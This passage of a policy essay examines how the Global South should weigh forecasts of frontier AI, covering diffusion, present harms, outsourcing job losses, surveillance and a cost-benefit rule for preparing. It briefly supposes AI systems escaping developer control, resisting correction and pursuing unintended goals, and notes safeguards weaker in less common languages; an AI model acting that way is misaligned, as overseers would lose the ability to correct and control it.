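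The experts were divided over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. On a scale from two or three actors to dozens, 46% leaned towards the low end and 54% towards the high end, with only 10% near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps have incompatible ideas about the technology. One expects larger models, more data and more computing power to keep bringing reliable gains, so that the frontier stays too expensive for most. The other expects new methods or chips to make frontier models small and cheap.

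Respondents aged 65 and over were also less likely to expect frontier AI to stay concentrated (32%) than those aged 35 to 49 (61%) or 50 to 64 (53%). About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration and 43% expected diffusion, so the overall 54% majority for diffusion came from the oldest respondents. This doesn't show who is right, but it makes the majority a poor basis for confidence that frontier AI will spread.

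### How long frontier AI stays in few hands

People who disagree about whether a few governments are enough mostly disagree about how quickly the ability to build dangerous AI systems will spread. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could address most of the problem if only companies in those two countries can build such systems for the next twenty years, but it would soon cover only a fraction of the problem if dozens of countries can build them in five.

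Adan expects many more countries to gain the abilities that a few have today, as development gets cheaper, technical knowledge spreads and key resources become free online. Open models speed this up. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run or modify it, and no government can recall the copies. A deal between two states would therefore have to cover what companies publish as well as what they build.

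The American and Chinese governments have opposing policies on the spread of frontier AI. Trump restricts chip exports and said after Shenzhen that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Both measures would help keep frontier AI concentrated. China promotes open models as a cheaper choice for developing countries, and Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. To keep dangerous abilities in few hands, Beijing would have to give up part of what it offers those countries.

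Still, as the UN's advisers noted, the frontier gets more expensive even as older systems get cheaper, so how long a two-state deal could last depends on which systems are dangerous. Some risks arise once systems reach a fixed level of capability. Adan's example is software for designing biological molecules, which could help someone make a weapon and needs relatively little computing power. Many countries may already be able to build it, and people everywhere could be in danger if any one country fails to stop its publication, so the United States and China can't settle that risk between themselves.

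Loss of control may be different, because the number of governments that matter could stay small for a long time if the danger comes mainly from the most powerful systems of the day and those keep getting more expensive. But if any system above a certain level is dangerous, a deal among a few governments only delays the problem until others reach that level. *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay, allows for such differences by proposing at least three overlapping regimes: one to establish facts about the risks, one to prevent an arms race between governments, and one to manage disruption. The US and Chinese governments could do much to prevent an arms race on their own, but finding out how AI is affecting people in Lagos requires the involvement of people there.

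If other countries will have to join eventually, they could be involved from the start or brought in later. Adan argues that rich states should involve them from the start out of self-interest, apart from any question of fairness. Countries that help shape an agreement are more likely to stick to it. Early talks among a few countries can settle on aims, such as stopping the spread of technology, that poorer countries see as a threat to their development. Excluded countries may also turn to a rival coalition.

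Her historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She cites two agreements that rich countries led, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and says they seemingly faltered because exclusion bred mistrust. But the investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France, one of the negotiating countries, withdrew, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Domestic opposition was a large part of why both failed. The minimum tax, by contrast, began in a small group and spread. A limit on building AI might not spread so easily, because a country that had just become able to build a powerful system would give up something valuable by joining.

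Someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers by 2030 can agree with the 54% who think frontier AI will have spread by 2035 and still want the United States and China to act first, because the most dangerous years would come before the spread. When to start wider negotiations would then depend on how long others take to copy the leading systems. Ten years would leave time to bring in other governments after the two had agreed, but if copying takes only one year, the wider negotiations would have to start at about the same time as the narrow ones.

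## The view that the forecasts are the wrong priority

Negotiations over frontier AI will mostly be about systems that don't exist yet, whether they involve two governments or all 193 members of the UN. Many scholars, campaigners and officials in the Global South think this is the wrong subject. They see AGI and loss of control as worries of rich countries.

Some critics say that AI already in use does harm that deserves attention first. Some say that poor countries mainly need access to AI, and before that electricity. Others distrust the forecasts, which they regard as guesswork or advertising. These objections need separate answers, because an official in Lagos could fully believe the forecasts and still put power stations first.

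### Harms that safety tests miss

A detailed case for putting present harms first comes from Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Model risks, in her terms, come from what a system is able to do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system on particular people. She gives four examples of the latter:

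- a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance
- a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse
- an automated welfare system that offers no appeal
- a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested

These are types of harm rather than named incidents, although she does cite a real case, found by the UN's scientific panel on AI, of machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

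Besides alleging neglect, Orembo says a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm elsewhere, because the harm depends on surroundings that the tests don't examine. Suppose two countries buy the same welfare software, and in both it wrongly cuts off one claimant in a hundred. Tests of the software alone would show no difference between the two countries. But in the first, claimants can go to court, and journalists can use the supplier's transparency report to find out what went wrong. In the second, the courts barely function and nobody reads the report.

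Her examples show a serious gap, but AI safety institutes can't fill all of it. Software for credit scoring or welfare need not involve frontier AI, and a bank regulator or a court is better placed to deal with it. An institute may reasonably leave such cases to another body, but in many countries no other body takes them up. The translation failure is easier for institutes to address, since they could add more languages to their tests. Orembo herself calls the frontier risks "legitimate concerns". She wants African governments to pool their experts in a safety institute under the African Union, which could test imported frontier systems.

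In *A new writing series*, which launched a Brookings project on AI safety and the Global Majority, Okolo (2025) wrote more bluntly that discussions had "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" and played down present harms. Several of her remedies concern measurement. Developers often report models' results on the American bar exam, and she would also test them on the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

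Not all of the project's contributors shared her emphasis, according to the transcript of its launch event, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, called AI safety "a form of technological theology" focused on undefined futures while data centres use up water and power in a region of rising seas. Jam Kraprayoon, speaking about Southeast Asia, emphasised a frontier risk. He expects better models to help criminals carry out cyberattacks, and the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia already have hundreds of thousands of operators. Grace Chege, of the African research programme ILINA, defined AI safety as preventing harm from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow with them.

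Campaigners tend to emphasise economic power. In July 2026 two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed the UN's dialogue on AI in Geneva. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the South supply minerals, water, energy and badly paid labour. The coalitions demand an end to this "extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data and publicly funded computing power. They also want to apply a principle from climate law that all states share a duty but those with the most responsibility and means do the most. They say the many AI summits have failed to tackle these issues. The summary of their statement does not mention AGI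 or loss of control.

### Electricity first

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and investor, said in November 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack ordinary electricity (Tony Elumelu Foundation, *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR’s Full Remarks on CNN’s Global Perspective*). In *The Inequality Gap Threatens to Dim Africa’s Bright AI Future*, published by his investment company, Heirs Holdings, he says that some 600 million Africans have no electricity and that Nigeria generates about 5,000 megawatts for more than 200 million people. That is about 25 watts each, enough for two or three LED bulbs. The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, says that large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts apiece, so a single model could use several per cent of Nigeria's supply.

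Like Elumelu, the Togolese internet policy specialist Folli Herbert Amouzougan puts the power shortage first, asking in Global Voices' *Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) whether AI is even imaginable on a continent with so little reliable power. But Elumelu does not strictly follow his own advice. allAfrica's *Africa Must Be Included in Global Digital, AI Revolution* (2025) reports that a month before the London event he said Africa must have a seat where the rules for AI are written. His bank is also building AI into everything it does. His companies sell power, so he would profit from the investment he calls for, though the shortage is real. His remark makes most sense as a claim about what to fund first.

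Arora, in *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, goes further and treats worry about AI as a luxury: "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to despair." Arora is a professor at Utrecht University who has spent two decades doing fieldwork in countries such as Brazil and India. Her argument depends on what people would have without AI. A Dutch patient who distrusts a chatbot can see a doctor, but someone with no doctor has no alternative to the chatbot. In the D+C interview *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, she describes Afghan women barred from education who learn from AI tools, and children whose parents can't help with homework or pay a tutor. She admits that the tools make things up.

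This is a good argument for letting people use today's AI, but it has little to do with the forecasts. Arora cites a Stanford index in which 80% of Indonesians and 39% of Americans are optimistic about AI's benefits. An Indonesian who finds ChatGPT useful may have no opinion about whether a much stronger system could escape control in 2030. Optimism also doesn't simply rise with need, since China tops her list at 83%, ahead of Indonesia, which is poorer.

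Officials usually make the point about access more soberly. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, says that countries with advanced AI industries fear misuse, which for him includes loss of human control, while developing countries fear "missed use", or going without AI's benefits in farming, health and education. Kraprayoon heard a similar concern from policymakers in Southeast Asia, who worried most about being left behind. Kapur (2025), in *AGI vs. AAI*, quotes Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, who wants African countries to decide first what they will use AI for. Kapur sees a similar preference for practical uses in India and China, so it is not limited to poor countries or those without AI companies.

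LaForge also identifies a conflict between access and safety. Licences for AI models, heavy reporting requirements and pauses in development would favour the large companies already in the lead and hold back newcomers elsewhere. The ten-year delay to superintelligence in *Plan A* would postpone whatever benefits it might bring, and people with poor healthcare have more to lose from waiting.

The severity of the conflict depends on what a rule restricts. Kapur's examples of useful AI include PlantVillage Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases for Kenyan farmers without an internet connection. A ban on training larger systems than today's would not affect Nuru, but a licence requirement for every model, or tight limits on chip sales, could stop a company in Nairobi from building a similar app. LaForge wants the risks that matter to developing countries to receive equal weight, and does not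 suggest ignoring misuse.

### Is safety a luxury good?

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) consider whether AI safety is a luxury good for African governments, meaning one that takes up a growing share of spending as incomes rise. On this view, ministers short of clinics, schools and power stations sensibly leave uncertain or distant risks until later. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but is incomplete.

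Their first reason is that the most important AI risks for Africa are already present: disinformation, misuse of surveillance, job losses and a growing dependence on foreign technology. The second is that politics partly determines how much development a government must give up for safety. Optimistic talk about AI hides its downsides, and large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. Some of the neglect therefore results from outside pressure rather than a free choice by poor countries.

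The first reason is stronger for present harms than for loss of control. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, given the breach that Australia reported, but a disaster on the scale of *AI 2027* is still only a forecast. A minister could accept everything Iluobe and Selvan say about disinformation and still regard superintelligence as a concern for rich countries.

Their ratings of national AI strategies fit the luxury explanation less well, because they rate Nigeria's strategy high on safety and Egypt's low, although Egypt is richer per person. One pair of countries can't settle the matter, but income clearly isn't the only factor.

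Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". Wiaterek and Perlo, in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*, call it a "false dichotomy". They have a point about money. A small team that follows AI testing costs very little compared with a power grid, so cancelling it would pay for little extra electricity. But skilled officials are harder to find. If a ministry has three people who understand AI, sending one to a week of talks on loss of control leaves two for everything else.

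### Whether the forecasts deserve belief

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the probability estimates themselves. They concede that claims about existential risk are necessarily somewhat speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late. But they argue that governments have to choose among risks, and give the example that governments don't spend much on the risk of alien invasion. Anyone who wants a government to act on a probability must therefore justify it, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources of justification.

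There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one, as insurers do with car crashes. There is also no theory comparable to the physics astronomers use to work out the risk of an asteroid strike. Forecasts of AI catastrophe therefore rest only on the forecaster's own judgement, though expressing them as percentages makes them look like measurements. A good record on other questions does not help much, since predicting elections well does not prove skill at predicting a unique event decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

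These critics dispute estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, are easier to check, and their record so far is mixed. The AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress had been somewhat slower than predicted.

Other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey moved their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence much earlier in a single year. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

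Simple extrapolation has fallen short as well. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a stricter version of the measure, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 11 and the faster rate by more than 50. An official who relied on the long-run trend could have been badly surprised.

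The forecast dates are still unreliable. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder by well over a year in a single update, and no finance ministry could build a budget around a date that moves so much. But a government that dismissed forecasts of rapid progress as hype would have made a worse mistake than one that took them seriously and allowed for error. This doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about catastrophe, because nobody can check probabilities of catastrophe against a record. Their argument doesn't show that the risk is small, however, and a minister who can't tell whether a catastrophe is 1% or 20% likely has no grounds for treating the risk as zero.

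### Who gains from the story

Other critics look at who benefits when people believe that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says companies building large models constantly announce that AGI is months or weeks away, which skews debates about how AI affects society. Hanna, in *The Myth of AGI*, connects such promises to Stargate, a huge US data-centre project, and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 but the Senate later removed. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff say that stories about an AI takeover distract regulators from the economic and computing power that a few companies already hold.

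Some critics object to AGI as a goal, whoever profits from it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to explain why their aims are worthwhile. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Development Knowledge Politics and Imagining the Future of AI in Africa* treats AGI as a continuation of older development projects. In its account, Harry Truman lumped very different societies together as "underdeveloped" and prescribed more production and modern science for all of them.

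The charge of self-interest applies better to promises about AI than to warnings about it. A company can raise money by telling investors that AGI is close, but it gains much less from Kokotajlo's call for severe limits on its research. Arora sees self-interest in the warnings too, complaining that academics and futurists make a living from "a binary narrative of doom". A forecast can be right whatever the forecaster's motives, but an official in Accra has good reason to trust a company's own timeline less than one from a forecaster with nothing to sell.

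### Risks with the same causes

Present and future dangers sometimes have the same source. If a company has not tested its model properly in Hausa, the model may give a patient in Kano the wrong dose. It may also tell a Hausa speaker how to break into a bank's computers, even though it would refuse the same request in English. Orembo wants tests to cover more languages because of errors like the wrong dose, and Kraprayoon wants developers to adapt their safeguards to less common languages because of misuse like the break-in. The same native speakers could work on both problems.

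Iluobe and Selvan give the political example of disinformation weakening elections and public oversight, which makes it easier for a small group to gather power through AI. They call disinformation a proximate risk, meaning a harm from AI in use now, and concentrated power a structural risk, meaning one that may grow as AI gets more capable. Arora and the Global Digital Justice Forum also worry about concentrated power. These critics have more in common with people who fear advanced AI than the argument over AGI suggests, although the two groups may never agree about superintelligence.

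An agenda can also add priorities without dropping existing ones. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) covers both immediate risks and remote, possibly catastrophic ones. In February 2026, a Global South network for trustworthy AI began work at the summit in New Delhi (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). At its launch, speaker Urvashi Aneja stressed how quickly organisations are putting AI into critical services where institutions are weak.

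The overlap has limits. Inspecting data centres for secret training runs would not help a farmer whose loan application was rejected by a computer, and a welfare tribunal cannot stop an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Governments short of time or staff still have to choose between such measures.

### What would show the view wrong

Researchers could test fairly simply whether attention to frontier risks crowds out work on present harms. They could compare governments that set up AI safety institutes with similar governments that did not, and see which did more about discrimination, privacy and faulty public services. If the countries with institutes did as much or more, the crowding-out claim would fail, though the harms would still need attention. A single attack could also change priorities. If criminals used a frontier system to shut down hospitals across the Philippines,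 few people there would consider frontier risk a foreign concern.

Elumelu himself raises a weak point in his case for electricity when he warns that AI is replacing call-centre workers and that robots could bring "jobless industrial growth". A power station ordered this year will still be running in the 2040s, so a government that builds it to supply call centres and factories is already making a forecast about AI. If machines take most of those jobs in the 2030s, the country will still want the electricity but will have planned for the wrong economy. If progress stalls and cheap AI tools mainly help clinics and farms, Elumelu will have been right to put power first.

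If the automated coder arrives around the dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, critics will find it hard to dismiss forecasts with specific dates as advertising, but if it is still far off in 2035, their suspicion will seem justified. Probabilities of catastrophe are harder to test, though repeated cases of AI systems resisting correction outside the laboratory would provide some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing.

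## The view that poorer countries should take the forecasts seriously

Some researchers, many of them African, think governments that hope to create jobs through outsourcing have their own reasons to act on the forecasts, even though they have no frontier AI companies. A government that trains young people for call centres is betting that companies will still pay humans to answer the phone in ten years. Kenya, which has made something like this bet, has almost two million digital workers by its outsourcing association's count, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Other English-speaking African countries have sought the same business for a decade.

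Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case that poorer countries should take frontier AI forecasts seriously, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define highly capable AI as AI that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and they expect it between 2029 and 2034. They exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore from their definition of the Global South.

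Supporters of this view argue that the same AI would do more damage in poorer countries because of problems those countries already have. They cite Myanmar as a warning. The share of its people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. The new online platforms brought information and business, but they also spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

### Work that AI may replace

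Poorer countries have long competed by selling cheap labour. Suppose an American company pays $20 an hour for a support worker in Ohio and $4 for one in Nairobi, so it sends the work to Nairobi. If software can do the job for $1, the company no longer gains from Nairobi's lower wages and can bring the work home without hiring anyone. Abungu and colleagues expect this to happen first to online work such as IT support and telemarketing, and later to factory work as robots improve. A country that loses those exports can afford fewer imports, while most of the profit goes to the countries that build AI.

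If AI eliminated jobs in both Kenya and Ohio, the American government could tax the companies that gained and support the Americans who lost their jobs. Kenya's government would find it much harder to tax profits made in California.

*What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, raises a similar worry based on the history of economic development. It argues that factories matter because their productivity tends to catch up with that of rich countries even where government is bad, which is not true of most services and farming. If automation keeps factories in rich countries, the countries with the weakest institutions lose the route to development that was most open to them.

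Industrialisation was already becoming a harder way for poorer countries to catch up with richer ones. Between 1990 and 2018, catch-up happened mostly in small groups of formal companies and did little for the wider economy. A country that fails to industrialise in the 2030s might have failed without AI, so a ministry shouldn't attribute the whole loss to AI.

The danger to jobs doesn't require AGI, however. Rethink Priorities cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 1% over a decade. He worries about "so-so automation", which is good enough to replace workers but not good enough to create much new demand for them. For example, a mediocre chatbot could cause a Kenyan call centre to close. There is little evidence that this has begun. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* mentions a chatbot at the African telecoms company MTN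 that affected the number of call-centre staff, but gives no figure.

### Weak institutions

Secret police need informers to watch people and clerks to read the reports. Abungu and colleagues expect AI agents to do both jobs cheaply and without rest. Agents could also send dissidents a constant stream of personal threats. As long as their owners could control them, armed machines would obey orders to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

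Strong institutions might stop a ruler from using AI this way, but many poorer countries have no data protection law or don't enforce the one they have. Their courts are often corrupt, and their campaign groups are short of money or close to the government. Police in Uganda say facial recognition cameras have helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the cameras will be used against the opposition.

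Abungu and colleagues overstate the case when they treat a history of repression as making future repression almost inevitable. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay are all on their list of former dictatorships, and each became a democracy. Their argument about weak courts is more persuasive because it concerns present conditions.

Rethink Priorities adds an economic reason to expect worse government. Rulers have often paid for schools and roads, and accepted some limits on their power, because they needed a productive workforce. If machines do more of the work, citizens have less to bargain with. Demand for minerals used in AI hardware could also enrich rulers who don't depend on taxpayers. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, rare earth mining boomed and helped finance the military regime.

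Forecasts of constant AI surveillance may lead an autocrat to adopt it, which is a problem for anyone who wants governments to take the forecasts seriously. Warnings about authoritarian uses of AI may do more good if they reach judges, journalists and foreign donors. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI companies might offer frontier models on better terms to states that credibly promise not to misuse them, but recognises that this could give outsiders unfair power over those states.

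### War, fraud and persuasion

Abungu and colleagues argue that a militia in Sudan could get AI weapons even if it can't build them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have all been accused of arming a side in Sudan's war. Militias can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers, and prices tend to fall, as they did for drones. Once a group has such weapons, it risks fewer of its own fighters in an attack, and its victims may struggle to prove who was responsible.

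Fraud needs even less equipment. Criminals in Ghana already use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and steal through mobile money, which many Africans use in place of a bank account.

The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do. They add that adult literacy is 66% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 89% worldwide, and that less educated people are more likely to believe false scientific claims. But a false claim on social media is very different from an AI system that has detailed information about its user and can respond to objections, and nobody has shown that a degree protects people against manipulation by such a system.

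They also fear that AI trained mostly on Western data will push other cultures aside, and that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could kill vast numbers of people. Mass death would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology. But unlike the other dangers, this one doesn't depend on local weaknesses, and a national plan could do the least about it.

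### What better AI could bring

Rethink Priorities is more hopeful about health and farming. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, and AI could speed up the search for drugs and vaccines. Text-message weather forecasts have raised crop yields in Sub-Saharan Africa by as much as 66%, and AI could make tropical forecasts more accurate.

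They doubt that such gains would make poor countries rich. The mobile money service M-Pesa reduced poverty in East Africa and helped families through bad times, but there is much less evidence that it made the economy more productive. A new vaccine still requires nurses to give it and refrigerators to store it. AI may help most with disease and bad harvests, but bad government and the loss of export industries do more to keep countries poor.

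A government could therefore take the forecasts seriously by preparing to use AI as well as guarding against it. Rethink Priorities wants donors to pay for the delivery system along with the tool. Its support for preparing rests on the prospect of AI transforming trade and medicine rather than escaping human control, because it does not focus on superintelligence.

### An African plan

Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI in particular, write its risks into national policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. In August 2025, 25 researchers set out a plan for Africa in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*:

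1. AI policy that puts first the human rights of the people most exposed to economic and social harm
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
5. a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union

Abungu is one of the 25, so the plan isn't fully independent support for his earlier paper. Still, in the survey data behind the plan, 30 of the 41 African countries assessed showed no activity on making AI safe, accurate or reliable. Only Kenya had relevant government policy, government action and work by outside groups.

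Most of the plan would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. People would still need to recognise cloned voices, and a language test can find errors in systems already on sale. The institute would be the part most relevant to frontier AI, but testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. The institute could pay to test models after release, but it would need their developers' consent to test them beforehand.

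### Do these governments have any leverage?

Abungu and colleagues concede that domestic measures may have "limited usefulness". If a government blocks a dangerous AI service, people can reach it through a VPN, which hides their location, and the computers running it may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want poorer countries to influence AI while companies are still developing it, which is only possible if those countries have something that AI companies or powerful governments need.

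Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some countries that seem to be bystanders do influence AI development. Their examples include India, Brazil and Singapore, which they count as part of the Global South. They named four sources of influence, three of which depend heavily on how companies build AI.

The first reason is that some developing countries may have enough computing power to host a frontier training run. A host country could make the company report the run, and could inspect the data centre and fine anyone who lied. Abungu and colleagues relied on an estimate that a data centre of about 10 megawatts could train the most capable models, and several developing countries had one that large. In 2023, India's fastest supercomputer for AI ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for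 more than a gigawatt of data centres there.

This claim is now much less plausible for most of the countries they discuss. According to the Institute for Security Studies, a single large language model can now need more than ten times that. The United States and China have most of the world's frontier computing power, as Rethink Priorities also note, and everyone else's share would shrink further if Trump kept his promise to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates, with its vast campus, may be an exception, but it needs American chips, so Washington has at least as much leverage over it as it has over American companies.

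The second source is the labour behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to give answers that the second one scores highly. Much of the labelling that AI companies buy is done in countries such as Kenya, where one contractor reportedly paid workers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested higher minimum wages and taxes for the industry, partly to protect workers and partly to make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

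The sums were probably always too small to slow anyone down. Hiring 1,000 Kenyan workers for 250 days at $15 a day costs a company $3.75 million. If Kenya's government raised that cost tenfold, the company would pay $37.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. The proposal could also backfire, because companies use human feedback to help make models refuse harmful requests. A company facing higher costs might use less feedback and still train an equally capable model.

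Training methods have changed too. Abungu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their point might "dissolve" if other methods took over. Companies now also use AI models to judge answers and train models on mathematics and programming problems that software can mark. Human raters still matter, but a strike in Nairobi would not stop a frontier training run. The case for better wages now rests on the workers' own interests. Rethink Priorities describes the work as badly paid and insecure, with little chance of moving to a better job.

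Third, Abungu and colleagues argued that developers in India or Singapore could make a safe open model dangerous by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a new purpose, so those governments' rules would matter. By 2023 a new technique had cut the memory needed to fine-tune one large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, little enough for a single graphics chip. Abungu and colleagues admitted that many fine-tuned models of the time copied the style of better systems without matching their knowledge.

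This claim has held up best. China now promotes open models across the developing world, and its best models are close to American ones in capability. India could require its developers to assess risks before they release a modified model, but someone in Vietnam could still release one without an assessment. No country can prevent such releases alone, so each government's influence comes from the others needing its cooperation. That gives other countries a reason to want India in an agreement and perhaps to offer it something for joining.

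The last source is diplomacy. During the AIDS crisis, African countries and allies such as Brazil and India pressed the World Trade Organization to put public health ahead of drug patents. In 2001 its members confirmed that governments could license other companies to make patented medicines. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led developing countries in demanding that rich countries make the largest cuts, and the final agreement reflected that demand.

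Neither precedent transfers easily to AI. The World Trade Organization decides by consensus, so poorer members could hold up business that rich members wanted. India was the world's third-largest emitter of carbon, and a climate agreement without it would have achieved much less. Few developing countries could do as much damage to an agreement on training frontier AI, and none has a veto over talks between the United States and China. They would have more power over a treaty on open models, since almost every country would need to join.

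Developing countries' diplomatic influence could also make AI less safe. Abungu and colleagues worried that these countries might push for looser rules if they came to see highly capable AI as essential to their growth. The belief that it is essential is now common among officials who fear missing out on AI's benefits.

Their list leaves out minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply. To raise the price, it suspended exports in 2025 and then replaced the ban with quotas. Rethink Priorities sees the country's minerals mainly as a source of bad government, and officials who live off cobalt revenue are unlikely to give it up for AI safety.

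### When preparing is worth the money

Influence over AI companies isn't the only reason to act. A government can also reduce the harm it would suffer, and a simple calculation shows when that is worth paying for. It should prepare if

p × r × L > V

where p is the chance that the forecast event comes within the planning period, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that preparing would avoid, and V is the value of the best other use of the money.

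All the figures in this example are invented. The collapse of a country's outsourcing industry would cost it $2 billion. By spending $5 million on preparation, the government could avoid 5% of that loss, or $100 million. If the best other use of the money would do $5 million of good, preparing makes sense once the chance of collapse is above 5%. If the money would do $50 million of good in health care, the chance has to be above 50%.

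Suppose two ministers agree completely about AI and both put the chance at 20%. One has no other pressing use for the money and should prepare. The other has a vaccination programme waiting and should pay for that first. A more alarming forecast would change the second minister's mind only if it raised her estimate from 20% to more than 50%. It might be easier to find a cheaper way to prepare.

The example also shows why doubting the forecasts doesn't settle whether to prepare. A sceptic who puts the chance of collapse at only 6% should still prepare if the money has no better use. Much of the disagreement over priorities is about V, even when people argue about AGI.

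The least certain number is probably r, the share of the loss that preparing avoids. Abungu and colleagues stress that weak institutions make the losses larger, but they also make preparation less effective. If weak institutions double the loss to $4 billion and cut r to 1%, preparing now would save $40 million in a collapse instead of $100 million. The chance of collapse would then have to be above 12.5% for preparing to be worthwhile, even if the money has no better use than before. If the money could do $50 million of good in health care, preparing wouldn't be worthwhile even if collapse were certain. The most vulnerable country can therefore have the weakest case for a particular plan, and may do better to train competent officials first.

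Preparation can also bring benefits even if the event never happens. If retraining call-centre workers would bring $4 million of benefits anyway, the original 5% threshold falls to 1%. But if the money could otherwise go to very good health care, the threshold falls only from 50% to 46%, so the side benefits do little to justify the plan.

### Can a small country do anything useful?

Malawi can prepare for the effects of AI even though, as critics may object, it can't change what OpenAI or DeepSeek builds. It can't change the path of a cyclone either, but it can still build shelters. In the calculation, preparing reduces a government's own loss without changing the probability p.

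The objection is much stronger against loss of control. No retraining scheme or data law would protect Malawians from an AI system that was killing people everywhere, so r is close to zero. Multiplying a tiny r by an enormous L can produce almost any answer, and a finance ministry shouldn't base a budget on the result. A small state's best option is probably to support other countries' efforts to make frontier AI safer, which may require only a diplomat's time.

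A second objection is that governments should build general resilience instead of planning for a particular forecast. Backup power keeps a hospital open after a cyberattack or a storm, and independent courts restrain a government whether it spies with AI or with informers. Better courts and stronger civil society would do much to limit the authoritarianism that Abungu and colleagues fear, though they insist that concern about AI in general is not enough. A government that distrusts all forecasts could start with these general measures and lose little by doing so.

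General resilience helps less when a government has to choose between industries. Rethink Priorities point out that industrial policy has usually backed sectors that seemed likely to keep needing many workers, and that AI makes such sectors harder to identify. A ministry deciding whether to train 50,000 people for call centres or for nursing still has to judge which field will need them.

The ministry can postpone part of its decision. It could decide now that if foreign companies cancel a fifth of their call-centre contracts within a year, it will stop subsidising the industry and start paying for retraining. This plan costs little until the cancellations happen, and the expert group that Abungu and colleagues recommend could monitor them. But nursing colleges take years to build and staff. If the ministry waits for the contracts to disappear before it starts building the colleges, the call-centre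 workers will have lost their jobs long before anyone can train them as nurses.

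## Where attention to the forecasts is concentrated, and why

A ministry can weigh an AI forecast against other priorities, such as a vaccination programme, only if someone there has read it. The evidence on who reads these forecasts is indirect. It comes from records of who makes the forecasts, which researchers answer the surveys, what people tell pollsters and what governments say in public. Much of it concerns attention to AI in general, which is far more common than attention to forecasts that machines will match people by 2030 or 2050.

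### Forecasters and the researchers they ask

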